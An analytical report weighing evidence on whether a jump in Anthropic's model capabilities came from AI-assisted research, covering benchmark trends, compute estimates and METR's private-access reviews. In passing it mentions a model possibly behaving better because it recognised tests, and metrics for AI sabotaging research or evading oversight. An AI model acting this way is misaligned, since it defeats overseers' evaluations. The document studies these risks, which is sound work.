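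Opus 4.7 does not show that the jump was a one-off and that progress had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller class of model than Mythos Preview. We would expect Opus 4.7 to be on the old trend line if the jump came from a single step up in size, but it could also be there if Anthropic's largest models had entered a lasting period of faster progress. The timing weakens the evidence further, since Mythos Preview had been in wide internal use for only about seven weeks and could have had little effect on Opus 4.7.

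A useful test needs several successors of the same class. Mythos 5, in June, was the first. It scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview after 63 days, which works out to about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. But the errors on both models' scores were large enough that its true score could have been 2 points higher, making the pace about 25 points a year, or 2 points lower, making it about 2. By November METR had a longer series. Cotra reports that METR, using private scores, found progress over the past year about twice as fast as in the year before.

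### What outsiders measured

The public record does contain an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in the same month as the Mythos Preview card, examined four measures: the public ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and a test of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data. This is a harder test than fitting a bend to known data, because a curve that only follows the noise will predict badly.

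On three of the four measures, progress had sped up. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other upward curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

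Epoch dates this industry-wide change to 2024, well before Mythos Preview, so an analyst who compares 2026 with a 2023 baseline will find a speed-up that has nothing to do with any advance at Anthropic. Epoch also noted that more frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress, and it repeated its analysis with daily values to guard against this. Anthropic's ratio has no such safeguard in the two-model case.

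METR records how long software tasks take human experts, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons agree fairly well with scores from the ECI method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 17 hours in the 61 days before Mythos Preview. At 4.3 times that rate, the highest of Anthropic's ratios, they would have grown to about 53 hours. Both figures are inside METR's interval,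 so its measurement is compatible with no acceleration and, barely, with Anthropic's highest ratio.

The intervals are wide because few of the test tasks were still hard for the models. In January METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

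*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The long-run pace is therefore much more reliable than the position of any single model, such as the one claimed for Mythos Preview.

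Fithian (2026) raises a problem like Lewis's in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparently rapid early progress may come from models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. Current models are far beyond that range, so this distortion should not affect a comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

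Later models also reached the ceiling of METR's tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. The tests could not measure the model's distance from the trend without finding its limit, so this judgement relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR reported a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on the model's performance on a task about training a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

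On 20 November METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is only about 11% faster than doubling every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, and because its trend follows the best models from any developer and so can miss a speed-up at one company.

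The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Because nearly all the trends in this section come from tasks with checkable answers, they probably overstate how quickly models are improving at research as a whole, which includes choosing what to work on.

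### What prevents a recomputation

To reproduce the AECI, an outsider would first need the scores on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The statistical method and Epoch's code are public. As Anthropic points out, anyone can apply the method to public scores, but the result is a different index. If that index showed no bend, Anthropic could reply that its own tests cover more skills or harder ones, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that explained the difference.

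Releasing the scores would not solve the shortage of hard tests. Anthropic's suite of automated AI research tasks used to give some assurance when models failed it. Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed nearly every threshold, so the company no longer uses the suite for its decision about automated research. New, harder benchmarks take time to become useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that its difficulty estimates may be too high for the newest benchmarks, because so few models have yet done well on them. The first model to do well may then get too high a score, and that is the model whose place on the trend is in dispute.

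Most researchers also could not run their own tests on Mythos Preview, and they have even less access to the unreleased models in METR's November assessment. Even for public models, METR warns in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may measure a model late or skip it. One missing model makes little difference to an industry-wide trend, but it can change the result in a series where two models can determine the slope at the end.

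Users of a public model can't always access everything it can do. Fable 5's filters on frontier model development cover much of the work that a test of AI research ability would include, so a low score could reflect the filters as much as the model's ability. METR tested Mythos 5, which is the same model without the extra safeguards, so a researcher with an ordinary Fable 5 account might not get the same results.

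## Why a trend does not reveal its cause

Researchers compare different causes of progress by converting them into one unit, effective compute. A model's effective compute is the computing power that the old training methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new model has eight times the effective compute of its predecessor, its developer may have used eight times the hardware with the same methods, or twice the hardware with methods four times as efficient. The benchmark scores would be the same either way, so more benchmarks or a more careful trend line cannot show which happened.

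This multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that a method helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on scale. Suppose the new method makes training 1.5 times as efficient on the old budget but 4 times as efficient on the doubled one. An engineer who adds the hardware first will credit the hardware with a factor of 2 and the method with 4. An engineer who adds the method first will credit the method with 1.5 and the hardware with about 5.3. Both calculations are correct, and a common compromise is to take the geometric mean of the two results, which gives the method about 2.4 and the hardware about 3.3. So even a developer with complete records has to choose a convention before it can report how much of a gain came from its ideas.

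### What outsiders can estimate

To split a gain in this way, an outsider needs to know how much physical compute went into both models, and how well the old methods would have done on the new budget. For pre-training, there is a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used, and many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. Developers who publish a model's weights reveal its parameter count and often the number of tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google normally publish neither for their best models. They also withhold the amount of compute they use for post-training and the results of their trial runs. Outsiders can see prices, speeds, release dates and scores.

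Outsiders estimate training compute from the supply of chips. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) guessed from Anthropic's overall compute that Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ operations to train, and later lowered the guess to perhaps half that. A commenter on the post got a similar number, about 1.3 × 10²⁷, by assuming that 300 megawatts powers about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that they run at 40% of their top speed for three months. Halving the power, the speed or the training time would halve the estimate. Commenters' estimates of GPT-5's size ranged from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

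A twofold error matters a great deal because outsiders usually calculate algorithmic progress by dividing their estimate of the total gain by the growth in compute and attributing the rest to better methods. If the true hardware factor in the eightfold example were 4 instead of 2, the factor due to better methods would fall from 4 to 2.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this subtraction to METR's time horizons. It divides the growth rate of the horizons by how strongly they respond to compute, then subtracts the growth in compute. It estimates that methods became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. An earlier estimate, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, was 2.83 times. The central figures agree fairly well, but the interval is wide enough that better methods could matter far more than hardware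 or somewhat less. Both estimates are also averages over many models, so they cannot establish what happened with any single model.

The largest recent attempt to separate the causes of language model performance covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with their training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model's training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field became about 7.5 times as efficient. On this evidence, if nothing else is known about a surprisingly good frontier model, the most likely explanation is that it used more training compute.

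But the same study found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. The statistical model gives each developer a single fixed advantage for the whole period, so the effect of a new discovery at one company, like the advance Anthropic describes, would be part of the unexplained variation in scores, along with the effects of fine-tuning choices, specialisation and luck. Between a third and a half of the variation is unexplained.

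### Three explanations of the jump

Any explanation of the Mythos Preview jump has to account for about 5.8 index points above the old trend, or about five months of progress. Anthropic uses a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute as an illustration, and at that rate five months of progress is a gain of about 2.6-fold. If compute grows about 4-fold a year and methods also improve about 4-fold, the yearly gain is 16-fold and the five-month gain is about 3.3-fold. This conversion is rough because it assumes that index points rise by the same amount each time effective compute doubles.

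A larger model could easily account for a factor of that size. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A model that much larger would need five times the compute to train on the same amount of text, or 25 times if the text grew in proportion. Price is a weak guide to size because it also reflects scarcity and profit margins, but even five times the compute would be more than enough to explain the factor.

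A research idea could also explain the jump, since a threefold improvement in efficiency is small compared with the 40-fold differences that Mertens and colleagues found within companies. The size of the jump therefore favours neither explanation, so outsiders have to look at the predictions of each.

| Explanation | Later Claude models | Rival developers | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
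| A larger model | One step up, then the old pace or slower until the next big increase in compute | Similar steps when they train at a similar scale | Compute figures; old methods doing nearly as well at the new size |
| One human research idea | One step up, which may spread to smaller and cheaper models | No step until they find or learn the idea | New methods beating old ones on the same budget; dated notes showing where the idea came from |
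| Help from earlier AI models | A growing distance from the old trend, as each model helps more with the next | Faster progress wherever researchers have equally good AI models | Advances arriving sooner across many unrelated projects |

At the start of April, before Anthropic had announced Mythos, Greenblatt expected the gains in Mythos and in Spud, a model that OpenAI was developing, to be "substantially driven by scaling up and/or improving pretraining". After the announcement, Greenblatt put the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at around eight months of progress, and recalled having expected something like five to nine months. Greenblatt had not written that expectation down, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast. Still, it suggests that someone who knew only that a bigger or better pre-training run was coming would not have been very surprised by the jump.

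The words "and/or" leave the main question open, however. Scaling up pre-training is the larger-model explanation, while improving it could be the human advance that Anthropic describes. Greenblatt also predicted that the gains would feel largest in skills that post-training does little to improve. That pattern would support pre-training as the source of the gains, but it would not show whether they came from a larger model or a human advance.

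Todd also considered that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up on tests where it had lagged. Another possibility was that the models had learned general skills of planning and correcting their own errors, which suddenly help on long tasks. That could change the trend even if nobody's research had sped up. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large training run most likely, but ruled nothing out.

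Later models give a little evidence about the cause. In September Anthropic kept its June interpretation, calling the jump "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". In the same card, Opus 5 scored 160.7, slightly above the 159.5 of Mythos 5, which belongs to a larger model class. In April the smaller Opus 4.7 had still been close to the old trend. If Opus 5 is still much smaller than the Mythos models, something other than size raised its score to their level.

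That something could be the human advance, now applied to a smaller model. It could also be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. In that case, the large model would still be the ultimate cause. Anthropic has not published the size of either model, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

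A developer could separate the effect of model size from that of training method with four training runs, using the old and new methods at both the old and new sizes. Full-size runs would cost far too much, but developers routinely test methods on smaller models and extrapolate. The comparison could not show whether a person or an AI model thought of the new method.

### From staff productivity to progress

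Two figures from the April card allow a rough estimate of how much AI was helping. Staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic thought that doubling progress would take about ten times that, or fortyfold. The simplest formula connecting productivity and progress is:

progress = productivity^b

Both quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI, and b measures how strongly progress responds to productivity. Fourfold productivity would make progress four times as fast if b were 1, and no faster if b were 0. Anthropic's estimate means 40^b = 2, so b is about 0.19. A fourfold productivity uplift then multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. On the company's own figures, Mythos Preview was making Anthropic's progress about 30% faster, which is much more informative than the published statement that the multiplier was below 2.

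Greenblatt got a different answer from the same starting point, estimating in a Redwood Research post that a true fourfold uplift would make progress 1.75 times as fast. That means 4^b = 1.75, so b is about 0.40, and doubling progress would take only about a 5.6-fold uplift. Depending on which estimate is right, Anthropic was a factor of ten or a factor of 1.4 away from its threshold.

This formula simplifies Greenblatt's own model, which attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs, which more productive staff do not speed up. Algorithmic research needs both labour and compute for experiments, and Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55. With experimental compute unchanged, four times the labour speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times as fast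 as before. Doubling the original pace would take a 5.3-fold uplift. Greenblatt understands that it would take about an eightfold uplift in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The exponent is very uncertain. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the rest of the model unchanged, a fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of 3.7 to 21 times. So the same survey answer could mean that Anthropic was far below its threshold or already past it. Anthropic's fortyfold requirement is above the top of this range.

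Some of the disagreement may be about what "uplift" means. Greenblatt's calculation takes the fourfold figure literally, but employees may instead have estimated how much longer their present tasks would take without AI. That number is much larger than the real speed-up, because people shift towards work that AI does well, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In April Greenblatt estimated that it might be anywhere from 3 to 20, while the real speed-up in engineering was about 1.6-fold. Because engineering is only part of research, overall progress would be only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR, whose findings Anthropic printed in its September card, also suspected that the staff's fourfold figure was too high.

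Anthropic and Greenblatt could both be right if "fortyfold" means a survey answer of 40 rather than a true fortyfold speed-up. But in that case, the b of 0.19 reflects how Anthropic's staff answer surveys as much as how research works.

The same arithmetic can test whether earlier models caused the jump. According to Todd, Anthropic's staff said in February that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive at the median. That would raise the pace of progress to about 1.14 times normal with Anthropic's b, or 1.32 times with Greenblatt's. To gain five extra months of progress, Anthropic would have needed such help for about three years at the lower pace, or about 16 months at the higher one. Opus 4.6 came out two months before the Mythos Preview card, and the models before it were weaker.

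Steady help from AI would also have lifted the models in between, instead of producing a sudden jump at one of them. This is the best public argument for Anthropic's conclusion that AI did not cause the bend, and it holds even with Greenblatt's less favourable numbers. But the argument concerns average productivity. If an earlier Claude model had suggested one crucial idea, the effect would hardly have shown up in staff surveys and would not appear in the formula at all.

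### What "humans did it" could mean

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI already does some of this at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. If a person has an idea and a model codes, tests and writes it up, whether the result is a human advance depends on whether the question is about the idea or the work of carrying it out.

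Choosing between ideas is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Suppose a team has 40 ideas but only enough compute to test five. It asks Claude to rank them and tests the top five, one of which turns out to be a breakthrough. If an interviewer asks whose idea it was, the team will name the researcher who thought of it. But if the team had picked five ideas at random, it would have had only a one-in-eight chance of testing that one. The researcher may not remember that Claude ranked the ideas.

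Asking how much later the advance would have come without AI is more useful than dividing the credit into percentages. If the breakthrough needed both the researcher's insight and the ranking, it would not have happened when it did if either had been missing, so each could be given all of the credit. The delay might have been a week if the team would soon have tested the idea anyway, or two years if it would have given up. An interview can't establish the delay reliably, because nobody involved experienced what would have happened without AI.

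The pace of progress without AI is just as uncertain, which affects how we read the trend. In April Anthropic reasoned that if overall progress had not sped up, AI could not be speeding it up. But in September Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI would be slowing. Suppose it would have fallen from 14 index points a year to 7, but AI kept it at 14. The trend line would stay straight even though AI had doubled the pace of progress.

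The wording of the threshold affects how this case would count. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's August report as describing a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". If that means the historical pace, a trend that stays on a straight line can never cross the threshold, however much of the work AI is doing. If it means the pace people could manage today without AI, a straight line shows very little about whether the threshold has been crossed.

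### Metrics for research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, and with what effects.

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on AI research tasks; the performance of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
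| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; how often AI-produced work has defects under different levels of oversight; incidents of AI subverting research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute is divided among activities; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do with and without human approval |

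About half of these mainly concern whether people can still oversee the research. Several of the others would help identify what is causing a trend. If AI were taking over research, we would expect researchers to spend less time writing code and more time checking it. We would also expect more of their company's compute to go into running models internally, and spending on compute to rise relative to pay.

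But each of these signs has other possible causes. Compute's share of spending also rises when a company buys a bigger training run, and this is the most important explanation to distinguish from automation. A fall in the compute needed for a given performance shows that methods improved, but not who improved them. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, and recommend combining metrics so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

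Experiments comparing people, AI and mixed teams would provide the best evidence of cause because researchers can control who gets AI, but they are expensive because they need skilled researchers as participants and tasks that resemble real research. Surveys are cheap, but METR complained in May that the framing and coarseness of Anthropic's questions made the answers hard to interpret. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than from a representative sample.

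Commercial secrecy limits what companies will publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how they divide their compute, and what share of spending goes to it, confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. This would show whether research was becoming more automated overall. It would not test Anthropic's April claim, which is about one advance, because all of these metrics describe a company's research in general. The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest, since it would at least record, while people still remembered, whether AI helped choose a research agenda.

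### What the hidden cause does to forecasts

The different explanations lead to forecasts that are hard to tell apart at first but soon diverge. On the old trend, Claude models gained 13.6 index points a year. If Mythos Preview was a one-off step, the following year should again add about 13.6 points. If the pace doubled permanently, it should add about 27. After three months, the two forecasts differ by only 3.4 points. The error range for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide, from 158.2 to 169.0, and the forecasts would take more than nine months to differ by that much. For most of that time, a forecaster who knew the cause of the jump would have a large advantage over one who had only the scores.

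A step that came from a larger model might slow progress for a while. Todd describes an unusually large training run as bringing future capabilities into the present. If compute budgets normally grow about 4.1-fold a year, a fivefold increase uses up almost 14 months of growth at once. Unless the company can keep raising its spending faster than before, its next models should fall back towards the old trend line. A better method would not use up the budget in this way, and the company could apply it to every later model, but nobody can predict when the next such idea will arrive.

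By November, METR's longer series pointed to a lasting speed-up, which also has more than one possible cause. One is faster revenue growth, which pays for more compute. When Todd wrote in the spring, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. A company whose compute grows faster will improve faster for as long as the money and chips last. If the speed-up instead came from AI doing AI research, each improvement could speed up the next until a shortage of compute for experiments slowed progress.

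Forecasts of what comes next depend heavily on how much AI contributes. In April, Greenblatt's median forecast was that AI would fully automate coding in about four years. If Anthropic's staff were four times as productive, Greenblatt would have cut that forecast to about 1.3 years, mostly because such a gain would mean the models were already more capable than outsiders had realised.

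## What reviewers with private access could and could not report

Anthropic holds the records that could show what caused the Mythos Preview jump. In April the company said that external reviewers had received more detail than it could publish. A high-access review, in which outsiders assess non-public evidence under a confidentiality agreement, can be far better evidence than a company's own word, but the fact that reviewers saw such evidence proves very little on its own.

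Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, hires biologists to test whether Alder 4 could help someone make a weapon, and gives them a technical annex that describes its new training method. Alder can then truthfully announce that outside experts have received details of the method. But nobody asked the biologists to say who invented the method, and they saw no logs that could have shown it. If one of them had doubts, the contract might have let Alder cut those doubts from the published findings.

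Readers need to know who the reviewers were, what they saw, what question they had to answer, who could edit or block their account, and whether they endorsed the specific claim. Anthropic gave almost none of this information about the reviewers it mentioned in April. METR publishes most of it with each of its reviews, so those reviews are the best available evidence of how much reviewers can establish with private access.

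### The review of the February risk report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of the arrangement. Anthropic shared both the unredacted and the redacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026 METR reviewed the unredacted text of a similar report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe through its own misconduct was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests.

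The next review, which METR published in May, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research. A small METR team received a private supplement with the questions from Anthropic's staff survey, an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

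METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* mostly criticizes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 privately put the chance at 45% or at zero. At the top of the survey, Anthropic also told respondents that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. In the survey's key table, it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower answers.

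Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to ask for clarification, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also wrote an updated version of the review that assumed Anthropic would correct the mistake.

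An outsider with only the public report could not have found this error, so the private access made a difference. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not rule out that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it had no particular reason to think so.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR's own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. The private material also suggested lower risk, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary.

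Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview, so months of public use could not provide the same reassurance about it. METR's review did not cover Mythos Preview, although METR sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April, a week after the Mythos Preview card came out. METR's agreement in May therefore does not support the April explanation of the jump.

METR also did not judge whether Anthropic should have left the unpublished evidence out of its report. METR's updated review rates the information as "sufficient", meaning that Anthropic presented the evidence clearly. A company could withhold the most important facts and still earn this rating if it described the rest accurately.

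The review recommends that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording and let respondents give very low probabilities. It also recommends tracking research spending and the efficiency of training methods over time. These measures would be better evidence of a change in pace than opinions about whether a model can replace a junior colleague.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it did neither. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR wanted later agreements to allow the company to redact but not to veto.

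### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR got the kind of evidence it had recommended in the autumn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

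The reviewers also saw a lot of data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes measures of pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of a future model's results. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion.

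METR was largely, but not fully, independent of Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the researchers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

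These ties might have biased the result in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of rapid progress could please investors, but a finding that AI was driving the progress could bring calls for regulation. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

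### How fast, and by which measure

METR's main benchmark result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. These dates also depend less on marketing and product testing than public release dates do.

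The figure is sensitive to how METR calculated it:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. When METR changed that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

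METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's pace before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. It added that models are approaching full marks on more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

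Most but not all of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They drew partly on evidence that METR could not publish, and METR was unsure how far the conclusion applies to other tasks.

### How much of it was AI

METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Outsiders could not have ruled this out without Anthropic's private figures. That leaves better methods, better data, more staff and help from AI as possible causes.

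For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. This is a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the answer. The amount AI added is even more uncertain because the pace itself is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, or three times as fast. With an 80% share, AI would be adding 24% to the old pace in the first case and 160% in the second.

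The interviews show how AI might speed up research and why its effect is hard to separate from that of hiring. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Both could be right, since AI assistants can also help new staff try more ideas.

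METR also saw informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under the assumptions behind Anthropic's April card about how progress responds to productivity, a true twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Under Ryan Greenblatt's less conservative estimate, the figure would be about 2.7. METR's guesses together imply an AI multiplier of about 1.8, which is between the two. This agreement is weak evidence, because such self-reports tend to overstate the real speed-up.

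AI was still mainly assisting people. Models could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

### What this implies for April

METR judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025, and this is the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's April explanation. Mythos Preview was in wide internal use by 24 February, so its developers must have done much of the research behind it by then. METR's judgement therefore makes it more likely that Anthropic was right that AI was not the main cause of the jump.

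METR's finding about compute also supports Anthropic's account, since the main rival explanation was that the company had trained a larger model. But the finding concerns the acceleration as a whole. A company whose total compute grows steadily can still use an unusually large share of it on one model, and that could produce a single jump in capability like the one at Mythos Preview.

None of this confirms Anthropic's more specific claim that people made a particular discovery without significant help from Claude. METR's published estimates are about the pace of the whole company, not who contributed to individual advances, and its "factors other than AI" could include hiring and better data as well as a new idea. METR gave no figures for AI's share in individual stages of training, so readers can't tell whether AI was helping most in the area where the April advance took place.

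METR's benchmark line starts in October 2025, so it combines months when other factors were prominent with months when AI probably mattered most. It would be a mistake to apply the 80% estimate to Mythos Preview, which comes from the earlier part of the line, or to use the April explanation as evidence about Anthropic's progress in October.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's control over METR's reviews changed during 2026, and so did its use of that control.

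| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | February risk report, private supplement and correspondence | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Misaligned models, 20 October | Internal version of the August risk report | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Pace of research, 5 November | Internal data, interviews and private August risk report | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

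Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied on a single document for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Anthropic redacted only one of the three reviews, the one with the deepest access. A reviewer who sees little gives the company little to redact, so an unredacted review is not necessarily a sign of openness.

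Anthropic announced a further change on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), reporting that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it relies on evaluators instead of publishing everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes a team of six people with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and its headline adds that the company has no veto over their published risk analyses. METR's eleven weeks of work were almost over by the time of the announcement.

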